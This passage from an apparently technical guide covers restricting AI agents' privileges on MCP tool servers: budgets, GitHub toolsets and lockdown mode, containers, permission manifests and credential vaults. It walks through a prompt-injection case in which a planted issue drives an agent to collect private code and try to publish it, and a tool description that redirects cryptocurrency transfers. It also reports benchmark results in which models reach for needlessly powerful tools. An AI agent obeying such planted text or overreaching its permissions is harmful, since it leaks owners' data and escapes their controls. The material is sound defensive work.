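where the sum runs over everything the agent has leased. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how many of the three properties the session already has: 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. No budget can buy the third. The agent sees these costs as it plans, so it can choose a cheaper route or return access early.

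The only figures for the proposal come from a short simulation, not an experiment, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings to make the mechanism visible. In the simulated build fix, the agent reads the code first, then leases write access for 6 minutes and returns it, at a total cost of 93 units. Leasing both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

In the simulated attack, an issue contains injected instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another. The owner then receives one request covering 22 private repositories when the agent should only be summarising issues, which is easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts. The ceiling blocks the agent from opening a public pull request. It blocks a second attempt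 after the budget has run out and the agent has lost its read access, because the session still counts as having handled private data.

The budget reduces how much private code the agent can read, but only the ceiling prevents it from publishing that code. The ceiling works only if every route out of the system passes through the program that issues credentials, and if someone correctly labels the tools that handle private data or reach the outside world. It is an open question whether an agent would request less access if it were shown how much of the budget each request uses.

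The ceiling also blocks legitimate transfers of private code. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve such a transfer as an exception, or that a trusted process clean the code and pass it to a separate session for publication. The owner has to approve the transfer before the agent writes any of the code to the public repository, since anyone can read it once it is there.

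## Restricting the tool server: exposed tools, containers and stored secrets

Narrow scopes and per-task tokens limit what a service will accept from an agent. The owner can also restrict the MCP server that holds the token by offering fewer tools, confining the server to part of the computer, and storing the token where the agent can't read it. These measures matter most when the token allows more than the task requires, as it did in the GitHub attack.

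### Exposing fewer tools

An agent can call only the tools that its MCP servers offer. GitHub (2026) groups the tools on its server into toolsets and enables five by default, which cover repositories, issues, pull requests, users, and the context the agent is working in. The owner can choose other toolsets or name individual tools. For example, an agent that only reads files and pull requests needs two tools, but the two toolsets that contain them would load 27 (GitHub, 2025). A short list also saves money, because tool descriptions take up space in the model's context. Loading 3 to 10 common tools instead of the default toolsets cuts that space by roughly 60–90%.

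GitHub's server has several other controls, and they differ in what they would have done against the planted issue:

| Control | What it does | Effect on the GitHub attack |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tools | Offers only the tools the owner names | Stops the leak if the agent has only `list_issues` and `issue_read` |
| Read-only mode | Removes all tools that write, even those the owner named | Stops publication through GitHub, but the agent can still read private files |
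| Scope filtering | Hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't allow | None, because the token allowed every call |
| Lockdown mode | Withholds text by people who can't change the code of a public repository | Can withhold the planted issue, along with genuine reports from outsiders |
| Sanitization | Removes invisible characters and hidden markup | None, because the planted text was in plain view |
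| Secret scanning | Blocks calls that would expose a credential in a public repository | None, because a salary is not a credential |

If the agent had only `list_issues` and `issue_read` and obeyed the planted text, it could at most read issues in the private repositories, and it would have no GitHub tool to publish them. To fix a bug, the agent also needs `get_file_contents` and a tool that writes. Both work on every repository the token covers, so the token itself has to be restricted to protect the private repositories.

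Scope filtering is mainly a convenience, since it hides tools that would fail anyway. It applies only to classic tokens. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub enforces the permissions when the agent makes a call. Someone checking a setup therefore can't tell what a fine-grained token permits from the tools the agent sees.

Lockdown mode comes closest to removing the cause of the attack. However, GitHub's list of affected tools includes `issue_read` and `pull_request_read` but not `list_issues`, which returned the planted text in Ntousakis's reconstruction. An owner who relies on lockdown mode should therefore test it with an issue from an outside account. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on two issues in a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server returned neither, apparently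 because the tester's token could not look up the issue authors' permissions. The tester had expected it to return the second issue, believing that its author could change the code. Refusing in cases of doubt is safe, but it makes the mode impractical for people who read other projects' issues.

The mode has also had a flaw that, according to Docker's *CVE 2026 48529*, could make a server with several users apply the first user's view of a repository to everyone else. The resulting errors could let an outsider's text reach the model.

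### What models choose when they have every tool

An owner who offers every tool has to trust the agent to pick the narrowest one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Across its 544 simulated scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose needlessly powerful tools more than 30% of the time. Each scenario gives the agent six tools that can all complete the task, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The narrow tools return temporary errors, and the agent has five turns. The benchmark records a violation if the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried all the narrow ones.

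The violation rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce unnecessary broad access. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary broad access rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success training models specifically to prefer narrow tools, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to about 27%.

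A cheaper remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and in some runs also instructed the model to follow least privilege. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

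| What the model received | Broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Broad tool at any point | Task completed without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone reduced the benchmark's violations by 19.3 percentage points, but mostly by delaying them. The model tried all three narrow tools, received an error from each, and then used a broad one, although a second call to any narrow tool would have worked. Adding the instruction to retry at the same privilege level did much more to keep the model from using broad tools at all. The content of the labels mattered, since labels that gave response times instead of privilege did not reduce violations on any model.

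Qwen3.5-397B improved the most but did not have the highest rate of safe completion. GPT-5.2 reached 68.9% with the instruction alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the benchmark's rule in only 1.5% of scenarios without any help, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped after three errors and reported them. The rates also depend on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up.

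Neither study included an attacker. Newer models may choose tools better, but an injected instruction can name a broad tool, and neither a label nor a line in the prompt can block the call. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels in addition to enforcement outside the model.

### Confining a local server in a container

A tool list limits what the agent can ask a server to do, but not what the server's own code can do. A local server usually runs with the user's permissions (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *AgentBound*, 2025). A server meant only to report the time can therefore read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and send them anywhere.

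Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 servers for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438 servers, system operations such as starting another program in 1,237, and file operations in 613. Many servers need this access, so the counts don't measure excess privilege. But if the scan was accurate, about three quarters of the servers have no file operations, yet any of them could read the user's files if it ran locally without confinement. The scan may have missed some file operations. When Bühler and colleagues used a language model to examine 296 popular servers, it classified 74.1% as needing to read files.

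A container limits the server to the files, network addresses and processes that the owner allows. This command starts GitHub's server for the issue summary with Docker, a widely used container system:

```
docker run -i --rm \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --read-only --cap-drop ALL \
  --cpus 1 --memory 2g \
  --network github-only \
  -e GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN \
  -e GITHUB_READ_ONLY=1 \
  -e GITHUB_TOOLS="list_issues,issue_read" \
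  ghcr.io/github/github-mcp-server
```

- **User:** The server runs as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator account. This limits the damage if an attacker finds a way out of the container.
- **Files:** The command gives the server no folder from the host computer, because it doesn't need one. A server that documents the Pacman code would need the project folder, which the owner could add with `--mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/pacman,dst=/work,readonly`. The `--read-only` option also stops the server from changing its own files.
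- **Resources:** The limits of one CPU and 2 GB of memory are the ones that Docker applies to each server in its MCP Toolkit.
- **Network:** The owner has to create the `github-only` network and add firewall rules that allow connections only to GitHub. The name alone restricts nothing.
- **Tools:** The last two settings apply GitHub's own controls from inside the container.

GitHub's suggested command for local installation also uses a container, but it sets no limits on the user, network or resources. Docker's *MCP Security* recommends CPU and memory limits and a read-only filesystem for every MCP server. Owners who don't want to write such commands can use Docker's MCP Gateway, a program that sits between AI applications and their servers. It starts each server in a restricted container and lets the owner list the permitted servers and tools in one place. Docker also describes options to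 verify where a server's image came from and to scan traffic for secrets.

### Permission manifests

Writing these limits by hand requires knowing what each server needs. AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, has developers declare this in a manifest, much as Android developers declare that an app uses the camera or the internet. A developer might declare that a server reads files and connects to the network. When the server starts, the user fills in the details, such as one folder and one web address, and AgentBound creates a container with exactly that access. It looks up the IP addresses of the permitted sites, allows them through the container's firewall, and blocks all other connections.

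Bühler and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the manifests from a server's source code. They report 80.9% accuracy, as judged by the servers' developers, but this figure is based on few responses. They sent manifests to 96 projects, and 74% did not respond. About 17 developers accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and 4 were still discussing it.

A more informative test compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 individual permissions (96.4%), but this figure overstates the generated manifests' accuracy because most servers need only a few of the 17 possible permissions. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working properly but would not give it too much access.

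The researchers then ran malicious and vulnerable servers inside the containers. One server, which they wrote themselves to steal an SSH key, succeeded when run without a container. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with restricted file access it couldn't read the key. AgentBound stopped all the attacks in eight of 14 servers from two public collections, some of the attacks in a ninth, and none in the other five. The protection added a few hundred milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to an average operation.

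One server supposedly used Google Maps but secretly tried to contact a different address, and AgentBound's firewall blocked the connection. Another server reported the time, but its tool description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a second server. AgentBound could not stop this, because the second server was allowed to make transfers and the container does not check who receives them.

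A container would not have stopped any step of the GitHub attack, because GitHub's server contacted only GitHub and needed no private files from the owner's computer. If the owner uses the remote version, which GitHub hosts, there is no local server to confine. A container is still worthwhile for other servers on the same computer, especially those from unknown developers, because it keeps a malicious server away from the files where the owner stores tokens.

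### Keeping the token away from the agent

The container command passes the token to the server as an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. GitHub recommends storing the token in such a variable or in a separate file with restricted access, and notes that some AI applications require it in their configuration file. But even if only a file's owner can read it, an agent that can run commands as that owner could read the token and call GitHub directly, bypassing the tool list, read-only mode and lockdown mode. The token would also enter the model's context, and the application might then copy it into logs, stored memories or generated code.

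Docker offers a secrets manager that keeps tokens out of environment variables. A stricter approach is vault-mediated execution, which Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe and test:

1. The owner stores a credential in a vault and specifies the one service it is for. This record is called a connector.
2. The agent's code prepares a request to that service using the connector's name. It never receives the credential.
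3. A trusted program outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the request, but only if the request is going to the specified service.
4. The service carries out the request and returns the result to the agent.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested their company's own vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the environment that an agent would use, first with a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and then with one for GitHub. All 16 checks produced the results they had defined in advance. GitHub accepted a request as authenticated even though the code had supplied no credential. They found no credential in the 20 environment variables or at 12 common storage locations, and none in the replies from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. OpenAI's service rejected a request as unauthenticated, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential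 there.

The FRED connector did not work because the vault was set up to send the key in a header. FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the request. The mistake exposed nothing, but it shows that a vault still has to be configured correctly.

Sixteen checks by a vendor on its own product are modest evidence. The researchers did not attack an agent with prompt injection or test whether a redirect could carry the credential to another site. They did rate how much a vault should reduce several threats, on a scale up to 25. Their rating for a credential sent to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, while the rating for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the smaller drop for excess permissions is reasonable, since hiding a token doesn't remove any of its permissions.

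Hiding the token also doesn't establish who is using it. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many MCP servers check authorization once and then store the resulting credentials without tying them to a particular caller. Another program that can reach such a server may be able to use the credentials without seeing them.

Scanning can catch some tokens that would otherwise leak. The remote GitHub server checks calls involving public repositories and blocks any that contain a secret, unless the user chooses to proceed. GitHub acknowledges that this won't stop leaks of other private data. A separate feature that GitHub (2026) released in May lets an agent scan code for secrets before saving it to a repository, but only when someone asks it to.

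A vault would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because it would have authenticated the agent's requests to read the private file and to publish it. Kenney and colleagues recommend a separate check, outside the model's control, on each request's destination, method and path. A rule that allowed only reading issues in the Pacman repository would have blocked the request for the private README, even if the token covered the whole account.
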